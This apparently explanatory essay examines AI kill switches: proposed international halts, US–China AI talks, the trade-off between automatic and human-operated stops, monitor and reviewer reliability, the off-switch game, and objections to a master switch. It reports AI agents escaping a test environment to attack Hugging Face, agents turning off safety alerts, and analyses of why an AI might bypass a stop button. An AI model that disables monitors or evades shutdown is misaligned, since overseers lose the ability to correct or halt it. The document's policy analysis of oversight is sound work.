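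These proposals work best on AI systems in known data centres, which Barnett and colleagues consider relatively easy to shut down. A system that had spread to personal computers might be impossible to find or stop. The last resorts they list for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. Either measure could do as much damage as the AI system itself.

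### Stopping training or stopping a running model

The draft agreement goes further than an off switch, because it would halt frontier development as soon as it took effect. It would ban any training run that used more than a trillion trillion calculations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between a hundredth of the limit and the full limit would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

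Under a limit on training, people could go on using existing models. That suits the aim of preventing superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), but the limit would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its agents at the time rather than training them. Barnett and colleagues recognise this problem and say that governments have to restrict inference (running trained models) if a dangerous model already exists.

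Barnett and Scher would therefore give the switch several levels, which could differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. They describe three stages: dealing with the immediate danger, a pause of months to years, and a moratorium of years or longer. They want a halt to continue until researchers have solved the safety problems, but admit that nobody has a complete list of them yet. An AI halt could therefore begin without anyone knowing what would end it, unlike a halt on a stock exchange, where officials know how trading will restart.

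### Why build it early?

Barnett and Scher argue that governments can build the switch without deciding to use it or agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A government that doubts the extinction argument might still want to be able to stop a terrorist group from using AI to develop a biological weapon.

Barnett and colleagues want construction of the switch to start soon because it could become infeasible if AI spreads too widely. More developers may publish their models' weights, more countries may start making their own advanced chips, and better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. They also cite 2025 forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, which would leave inspectors with far more chips to find.

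This is a good argument for starting to keep records of chips, which costs little. Preparing the rest of the switch is harder to separate from using it, because countries would have to move their chips and let inspectors in before anyone could order a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that verification might also leak sensitive information. A government that doubted the danger would be accepting substantial burdens for a switch it never expected to need.

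Barnett and Scher also consider a smaller version that would work only inside the United States. It would need no treaty, and it could include the shutdown procedures that California's expert panel wants developers to work out with cloud companies.

### Who would press it, and when?

Barnett and Scher of MIRI leave open who would hold the switch, mentioning the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries as possible holders. The United States and China each have a veto on the Security Council, so it could not order a halt that either of them opposed. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that would begin with only those two countries, because a small group can change the rules quickly. Other governments might be reluctant to accept rules that the two countries could change without them.

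Deciding when to press the switch is at least as difficult. Barnett and Scher want researchers to work out which abilities and behaviours in a model should lead to a halt, and to forecast when models will show them. The decision has to anticipate the danger, because a halt may be useless once a model has escaped human control. The FAA warns rocket operators against rules that trigger a halt too late.

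A false alarm could shut down useful AI work in every country. Barnett and Scher ask how many false alarms would be acceptable to avoid missing a real emergency, but they do not suggest an answer. They also observe that the same evidence alarms some people but not others, so even a serious incident might not persuade every holder to act. If a halt looked likely, developers might rush to finish training before it began, much as traders may sell before a circuit breaker trips.

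### Could a country carry on in secret?

A halt could fail if one government closed its known data centres and kept training in a hidden one. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They would also have inspectors interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

Their reply is fairly convincing for the largest projects, but it will weaken if better algorithms let a small hidden cluster do the work of a large one. The draft would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms. Enforcing that would be harder, because researchers can develop an algorithm without a building full of chips that satellite images or electricity use might reveal.

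Barnett and Scher suggest that if monitors suspect cheating, they should do a more thorough check, such as sending in inspectors or reading the computers' logs, before anyone responds. The draft agreement provides for sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. A wrong accusation could therefore lead to the sabotage of a harmless data centre.

Instead of an agreement, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Barnett and Scher object that deterrence works only while each side can see what the other is doing and can interfere in time. They rate the risk of war as high under that arrangement and low under a shared off switch.

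### Who loses by stopping?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also admit that their plan gives up America's lead, because the leader can lose more even under a rule that binds both countries equally.

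One answer is for both countries to stop at the same time. Barnett and Scher also consider having the United States stop first and use its lead to negotiate. Because stopping would be a sacrifice, it would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. But six months is very little time to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, and the United States would lose its lead if the talks failed.

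President Trump is unlikely to take that risk. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he said in November, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's name for AI.

### Would it give one authority too much power?

A body that could stop AI everywhere might use that power against its rivals while exempting its own projects. Barnett and Scher reply that a treaty that its members enforce together, with the same obligations for every country, would be harder to abuse than a halt that one country imposed after winning the AI race. They also want protection against hackers, officials who seize control of the switch, and AI systems that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

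Their comparison with a single victorious country is reasonable, but it sets a low standard. They rate the risk of a shared off switch locking in a harmful regime as medium, the same as for today's arrangement, in which governments mostly leave AI to companies. They prefer the off switch because they think it reduces the risks of misuse, war and losing control of AI. A reader who considers those risks small would have much less reason to accept the danger of abuse.

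### An atomic agency for AI?

Barnett and Scher mention an "IAEA for AI" among the new institutions that might run an international switch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot switch off a reactor or stop a weapons programme. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later.

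An AI agency with similar powers could help governments detect a forbidden project and confirm that it had stopped. Governments would still have to decide to stop the project and carry out that decision themselves. They might accept such an agency more readily than a master switch, because it could not shut down anything on their territory.

Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting nuclear material in at least one respect, because enriched uranium has relatively few uses, whereas the same chips can run a dangerous model or a harmless one. Inspections are also better suited to finding a data centre that takes months to build than to stopping an attack that lasts three days.

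Barnett and Scher point to other precedents, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They admit that neither is a close match, because AI is likely to be extremely useful economically and militarily before it reaches the point where they think development must stop.

### What the United States and China have agreed

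No government is known to have agreed to build an international off switch. The United States and China have agreed only to a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House announced the channel and the dialogue on 25 September, after Xi Jinping visited Washington. China confirmed both the next day in almost identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

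The announcement did not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. VOA also notes that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Australia would not necessarily have received a warning through a channel between the US and China.

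US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments have announced nothing that would let either country stop an AI system in the other.

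Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

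Trump has made conflicting statements about going further. Frudd reports that he said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would surely include an international off switch. Days before the summit, Washington had stepped up its efforts to limit China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors count their chips while they are in a dispute over chips.

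Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether that round produced anything. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US–China relations could support for now.

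## Automatic and human-operated switches compared

The MIRI researchers did not settle how many false alarms are worth accepting. The answer depends partly on whether a person or an automatic switch acts on the alarm. A person who checks the alarm first can prevent a needless stop, but if the system is dangerous, it keeps running during the check.

### Speed

Automatic switches usually act faster than human-operated ones. In March 2020, US share trading halted promptly when the index crossed its limit, while staff at the Chicago futures exchange needed about a minute to stop trading by hand. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents.

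OpenAI has since shortened these delays. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS service, which computers use to look up addresses. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

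In November, OpenAI announced a central kill switch called Control Room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before it answers a request from any job, and Control Room denies permission if the job has been stopped. OpenAI says the job's output ends within 35 seconds of the order to stop. Researchers can give that order, and so can the monitoring systems if a problem is severe enough, so Control Room can serve as a human-operated or an automatic switch.

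In the September case, detection took longer than reaching a person, so a faster monitor might have saved more time than automating the decision. A fast order also doesn't guarantee a fast stop. Control Room ends a model's output, but a program that an agent has already started on another company's server would keep running. Starship stayed intact for tens of seconds after its computer ordered its destruction.

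### False trips and missed trips

Both automatic and human-operated switches have stopped things needlessly and failed to stop them when they should have. Officials needlessly ended the first flight of the Electron rocket, and an automatic breaker closed China's markets twice in four days. At Waterfall, a dead man's pedal failed to stop a train after its driver lost consciousness, and Knight Capital's staff let a faulty program trade for 45 minutes.

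The automatic switches failed because a limit or sensor did not match the danger, whereas people at Knight and OpenAI failed to act on accurate warnings. An automatic switch connected to those warnings would have helped, but a person is still better able to stop a system that fails in a way nobody foresaw.

These cases can't show which kind of switch fails more often, because investigators rarely examine a switch that worked or a person who cleared a false alarm.

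### Pressure and accountability

A human operator is under the most pressure during an emergency, while an automatic switch applies its limit regardless of who is in charge. The guard at Waterfall found it hard to overrule a driver, and an engineer might find it just as hard to halt an expensive experiment that a senior colleague wants to finish.

With an automatic switch, the pressure falls on the people who set the limit or can disarm it. China's regulator, for example, suspended its stock-market circuit breaker after four days. This pressure is easier to resist because there is time to involve somebody independent, as when Air Force staff wrote the mission rules for SpaceX's rocket.

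AI agents can also interfere with a switch. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system while working on two coding tasks. Once an alert is off, it can't prompt a person or an automatic switch to act.

A named decision-maker doesn't always give reasons, although people often assume that it is easier to hold someone to account for a human decision. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the June order to Anthropic without explaining the risk, whereas anyone can read the US circuit-breaker rules before they halt the market. Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025) summarises the case for human control in the debate over autonomous weapons, where supporters argue that moral reasoning and responsibility are uniquely human.

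An automatic switch is accountable in this way only if its rule is clear. When an AI monitor classifies an agent as deceptive, there may be no fixed limit to check. Investigators would need the record the monitor read, the explanation it generated, and the name of the person who allowed it to act alone.

### When to stop without waiting

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm about an AI system. The operator can stop the system at once or leave it running while somebody reviews the alarm. Stopping at once costs less on average if:

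(1 − P) · r · C < P · (h · T + m · H)

- P is the chance that the alarm is real.
- r is the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches.
- C is the cost of a needless stop.
- h is the harm per minute while a dangerous system runs.
- T is the length of the review in minutes.
- m is the chance that the reviewer wrongly clears a real alarm.
- H is the harm that follows from that mistake.

The left side is the average saving from a review. It includes r because a reviewer who fails to recognise a false alarm will stop the system anyway. The right side is the average harm from waiting, both during the review and after a mistaken all-clear. The rule assumes that the stop works and prevents any further harm, and it leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

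Here is an example with invented figures. One session in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. The reviewer catches 90 per cent of false alarms and never clears a real alarm, so r is 0.9 and m is 0. A needless stop costs $2 million, and a dangerous system does $100,000 of harm a minute during a 30-minute review.

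More than 99 per cent of the monitor's alarms are false, even though it seems accurate, because safe sessions are so much more common than dangerous ones. Waiting for the review therefore causes far smaller losses than stopping at once. The result changes if a second, independent monitor of equal quality must agree before the alarm counts.

| | One monitor | Two monitors that must agree |
|---|---|---|
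| Dangerous sessions per million | 100 | 100 |
| Real alarms | 90 | 81 |
| Dangerous sessions missed | 10 | 19 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is real (P) | 0.9 per cent | 45 per cent |
| Average saving from a review, per alarm | $1.78 million | $0.99 million |
| Average harm from waiting, per alarm | $27,000 | $1.34 million |
| Cheaper choice | Wait | Stop at once |

With these costs, stopping at once is cheaper whenever P is above 37.5 per cent. A less reliable reviewer or a greater danger would lower that threshold. If the reviewer wrongly cleared one real alarm in ten, and each mistake led to about $2 billion of harm, stopping at once would be cheaper even with one monitor. Two people can therefore accept the same rule and still disagree about whether to stop at once, if one fears a catastrophe and the other expects a modest data breach.

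### What the second monitor costs

Adding the second monitor nearly doubles the missed trips, from 10 to 19 in every 100 dangerous sessions, because both monitors have to detect the danger. The operator could stop the system automatically when both monitors raise an alarm and ask a person to review the alarms that only the first one raises. But in a million sessions, that person would have to review about 9,900 alarms to find nine real ones.

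The benefit also depends on the monitors making different mistakes. If the second monitor confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, P would rise only to 1.6 per cent, and waiting would still be better. The second monitor would have to reject nearly 99 per cent of those false alarms to make stopping at once worthwhile. Two monitors that one company has trained on similar examples may well misread the same harmless session. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls for multiple overlapping controls that are independent of one another, and warns that models may attack the controls.

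OpenAI already uses a chain of monitors. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer that checks a model's internal activity for worrying patterns and accepts some false alarms so that it misses less. A second AI model then reviews the agent's reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the case in more detail. OpenAI also reviews a random 5 per cent of the sessions that the first layer does not flag, which should reveal some of what that layer misses.

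This monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When OpenAI replayed the July attack, its monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. OpenAI has published no independent check of this result. The decision rule also requires the monitors' false-alarm rate, which OpenAI cannot measure by replaying one attack.

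### How reliable are the reviewers?

In the example, the reviewer never dismisses a real alarm. Research on automation bias suggests that this is too optimistic if the reviewer relies on an AI system's summary of the evidence. Most of the studies come from medicine, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be in a security team.

In 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3 per cent for this group and 84.9 per cent for the other, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.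 The difference was probably larger on the three cases with flawed advice, since the averages cover all six. About 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong automated suggestions, but it doesn't solve the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers.

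Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points. The participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* were mostly nurses, and they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. The same article contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice. Specialists doing a familiar task may be better at ignoring bad suggestions.

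Checking an agent's work is usually a less familiar task. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, and explanations do not consistently help. If an investigating agent wrongly concludes that a long record of hacking activity is harmless, a hurried reviewer may well agree.

Giving the reviewer a second opinion is one promising remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians. Researchers told half of them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and showed them a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

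Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and stop trusting the machine. Staff who hear too many false alarms respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Intensive-care nurses respond to 150 to 400 alarms per patient in a shift, and only 5 to 13 per cent of alarms lead to clinical action, according to figures in *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports that staff silence, disable or ignore alarms as a result.

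Training makes a limited difference. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* counted a nurse's response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Effective responses rose from 38.9 to 46.93 per cent after the hospital introduced a manual, which left more than half ineffective. Shorter rotas may not help much either. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a 2024 survey of 70 German nurses, found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though a survey of that size could miss a modest difference.

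The reviewer in the one-monitor example would see 111 false alarms for every real one, a much worse ratio than in intensive care. After a few weeks, m would probably rise above zero. Filtering out false alarms before they reach a person is therefore likely to help more than telling people to pay attention.

### Would the system let a person stop it?

A human-operated switch may also depend on the AI system not interfering with it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a system would have a reason not to interfere. It imagines a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants but is unsure whether that person would like the action it is considering. The robot can act immediately and bypass the switch, turn itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or turn the robot off.

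Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20. The robot can expect these values:

- Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the judge allows the good action and blocks the bad one.
- Deferring to a judge who errs with chance e yields 6 − 14e. The judge blocks some good actions, which costs 6e, and allows some bad ones, which costs another 8e.

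In this example, the robot does best to defer unless the judge is wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the robot learns which it is from the person's choice.

The conclusion weakens as the robot becomes more confident. If the action had a 95 per cent chance of being good, acting immediately would yield 8.5, and deferring would be better only if the judge erred less than about 9.5 per cent of the time. A robot that was certain would have a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing a person is sometimes right, since a driverless car should not let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off. But by the same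 reasoning, a confident AI system would have more reason to bypass a reviewer with alarm fatigue.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with too little confidence in its own judgement does less useful work. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Criticisms of the off-switch game

The person in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, but only the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

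| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and block it on the old one, which yields 1 on average. Running old code without asking and asking only about new code yields 1.75. An assistant that shares the person's goals can therefore have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

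The game also assumes that the robot wants what the person wants. Developers often train agents by rewarding results, so an agent may pursue the reward instead. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) explains how a learning robot might discover that it earns more reward if nobody can press its stop button. In the paper's simple simulation, a trained robot earned 9,967 points when left alone and 5,655 when a simulated person kept interrupting it. Riedl and Harrison propose switching an interrupted robot's sensory input to a simulation where it still seems to earn rewards. This would be difficult to arrange for an agent working on the internet.

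Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out what the person wants and then decide for itself. The game also leaves out the demands that oversight places on people's attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies the related problem of when an agent should ask for help if people can review only some of its decisions.

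The off-switch game is a good argument for training AI systems to accept correction, but a weak reason to rely on their cooperation in an emergency, because nobody can yet confirm that a frontier model has the goals the game assumes. A switch on separate equipment does not depend on the agent's cooperation, whether a person or a machine triggers it.

### Automatic pause with human restart

An operator can combine the two designs by letting a machine pause the system and a person decide whether to restart it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that judges a long-running agent's actions as a whole rather than one at a time. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

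This changes the calculation because the same reviewer checks the alarm either way. If the reviewer is as likely to make a mistake in both cases, r and m no longer affect the choice. Pausing first costs less than reviewing a running system if:

(1 − P) · c < P · h · T

Here c is the cost of pausing a harmless session during the review. With one monitor and the earlier figures, pausing first is cheaper if a 30-minute pause costs less than about $27,000, or $900 a minute. Most pauses of a single coding agent would cost far less. The operator can therefore pause a session over an alarm that is almost certainly false, even though the same alarm would be far too weak to justify a $2 million stop.

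The pause must be safe and cause little disruption. A rocket cannot pause in mid-flight, and a hospital may need a model's answer within seconds. Pausing a company's research is also much more disruptive than pausing one session. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. An operator should want much stronger evidence before letting a machine trigger a stop that large.

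Reviewing every pause would also take a lot of work. With one monitor, a million sessions would produce about 10,000 alarms, which would take 5,000 hours to review at half an hour each. Requiring the second monitor to agree would reduce that to about 90 hours, but the switch would more often fail to trip when it should. An operator with few reviewers may have to accept those extra failures, because people who must clear thousands of pauses are likely to start approving restarts without reading the evidence.

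It also matters who approves the restart. In OpenAI's design it is the user, who knows the task best but also wants it finished. That may be acceptable for a minor alarm, but a serious one should require approval from someone who has no stake in the work and understands what went wrong. The people who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July did not understand what had gone wrong.

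## Whether a single master switch is advisable

An operator can pause one coding agent on weak evidence because a mistaken pause does little harm. A master switch could stop several developers' models at once, so a mistake would do far more harm. The switch could be a single mechanism that cuts systems off directly, such as an expiring licence required by every AI chip, or a single authority that orders companies to use their own switches. Most objections to a master switch apply much more strongly to the mechanism than to the authority.

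### The case for a master switch

When an incident involves several companies, no single company may be able to stop it. In July, Hugging Face could see the attack but could not switch off OpenAI's agents. If the agents had been running on several developers' models, stopping one developer's agents would have left the others running, perhaps with keys and code that the stopped agents had left behind. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, describes a similar problem with worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. If somebody used AI to spread a worm, he says, people would have to stop every copy at the same time.

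Officials might also have no time to negotiate with each developer. The June order took effect within hours because one company controlled both models. If an order covered five developers, each would reasonably ask for evidence before switching off its main product. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that swarms of rogue agents could "take over the entire internet" within six to 12 months. Nothing so far has come close to this forecast, but the agents in July spread from one machine to several clusters in under 13 hours.

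A company that shuts down its AI alone may lose customers to rivals that keep running. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even when it is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. If all companies have to stop together, none of them gains an advantage.

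A company's own switch could fail, too. ICLE's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion article against the AI Kill Switch Act, describes the kind of scenario that it says inspired the bill, in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. Somebody might then have to cut the servers' power or network connection from outside, and would need the legal right to do so.

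Lawmakers can decide before a crisis whether the government has the right to stop AI systems. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that, without legislation, the US government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions" such as export controls. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, says the June order failed because officials had no trusted, standard process for testing the claim against Anthropic and choosing a proportionate remedy. The most persuasive argument for a master switch is that a frightened government without one will still try to stop AI systems, using whatever existing law comes closest to fitting.

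The June dispute and the July attack each involved one developer's models, so neither required an industry-wide stop. Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The argument for stopping many companies at once therefore depends on a kind of incident that has not happened yet.

### No single place to cut

Nobody controls AI as a whole, as Thierry Poibeau of France's national research centre told RTL Today. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, compared a universal switch to shutting down the internet worldwide, and told IT Brew it was "near impossible to implement today". In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. People would have to find all of it before shutting it down.

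A master switch could leave out minor uses of AI, such as sorting photographs on a phone. A few developers and cloud companies control the computers that run the leading closed models, whose weights the developers don't release. Vermeer calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable, but he considers a worldwide one almost impossible. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, says an emergency shutdown is practical for a centralised system that its operator fully controls. Shutdown becomes much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines.

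The objection therefore rules out a button for all AI, but an authority could still send the same order to half a dozen companies. The order would stop their models, but not programs that the agents had already started elsewhere or copies of a model on other people's computers.

### Published weights

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use or ban a user. A switch for closed models therefore controls access to a dangerous ability only until someone publishes the weights of another model that has it.

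Several groups measured that delay in 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch index for hacking to assess the newer GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | How far open models were behind |
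|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter comparison |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

On these figures, a switch over closed models would cover a new ability for roughly four to seven months after its release. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and restricted access because it could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

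Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but there is independent evidence that the model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. No government or company can now switch off every copy of GLM-5.3.

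It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its latest result suggests open models are catching up at hacking. Barry's later figure, from a different set of tests, doesn't show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's average gap in general ability was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than in 2026.

The true gap may also be longer than four to seven months. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. It also says leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.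 The gap is also measured only from a closed model's release, so a switch that covered developers' internal use would start covering the model earlier.

A switch over closed models would cover the newest and most capable systems. That advantage would last only until an open model catches up, and people should use those months to repair the weaknesses it could exploit. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Later, a model of the same ability may run on a home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that this happened within a year. Even a power to close data centres would not stop a model running on a home computer.

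### Hospitals, banks and networks

Papernot expects cutting off computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch, because it would also stop the legitimate work of institutions that depend on AI. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt a business overnight, and that a switch could do economic harm if officials used it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, thinks smaller companies are at greater risk because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

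Hospitals and banks can prepare by listing where they use AI, choosing a second supplier and keeping a way to do essential work without it. They would need these plans even if no government had a switch, since a model can fail or come under attack. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, considers growing dependence on AI a more concrete risk than AI developing a will of its own.

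If an order stops only one model, preparation largely answers the objection. In June, Anthropic's customers could switch to an older Claude model or to another company's. If every leading developer had to stop at once, the second supplier would have to stop too. A hospital would then need a fallback that the switch could not reach, such as staff who could take over the work or an open-weight model on its own computers.

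Security teams would also need a fallback in case a master switch shut down the models they use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July. If the company had used a closed model instead, an order to shut down all closed models would have stopped OpenAI's agents but also removed one of Hugging Face's defences.

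The earlier rule for when to stop without waiting shows how much evidence such a large stop requires. Suppose two monitors agree, so the chance that the alarm is real is 45 per cent, and the reviewer is as quick and accurate as in the earlier example. Suppose a needless stop of the whole industry costs $2 billion (an invented figure). Stopping at once is then cheaper only if a real incident would do more than $2.2 billion of damage during the 30-minute review, or about $73 million a minute.

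Very few incidents would do damage that fast, so an autonomous trigger for a master switch is hard to justify. A published trigger might also cause a rush itself, as China's circuit breaker may have done. Even if a person makes the decision, the disruption from stopping every developer at once remains a strong objection, and that disruption will grow as more services depend on AI.

### Attackers and abuse

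Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. An attacker who blocked those messages for a few minutes could stop every chip that relied on them. As with chip licences, a longer interval between messages would reduce that danger but make the switch slower.

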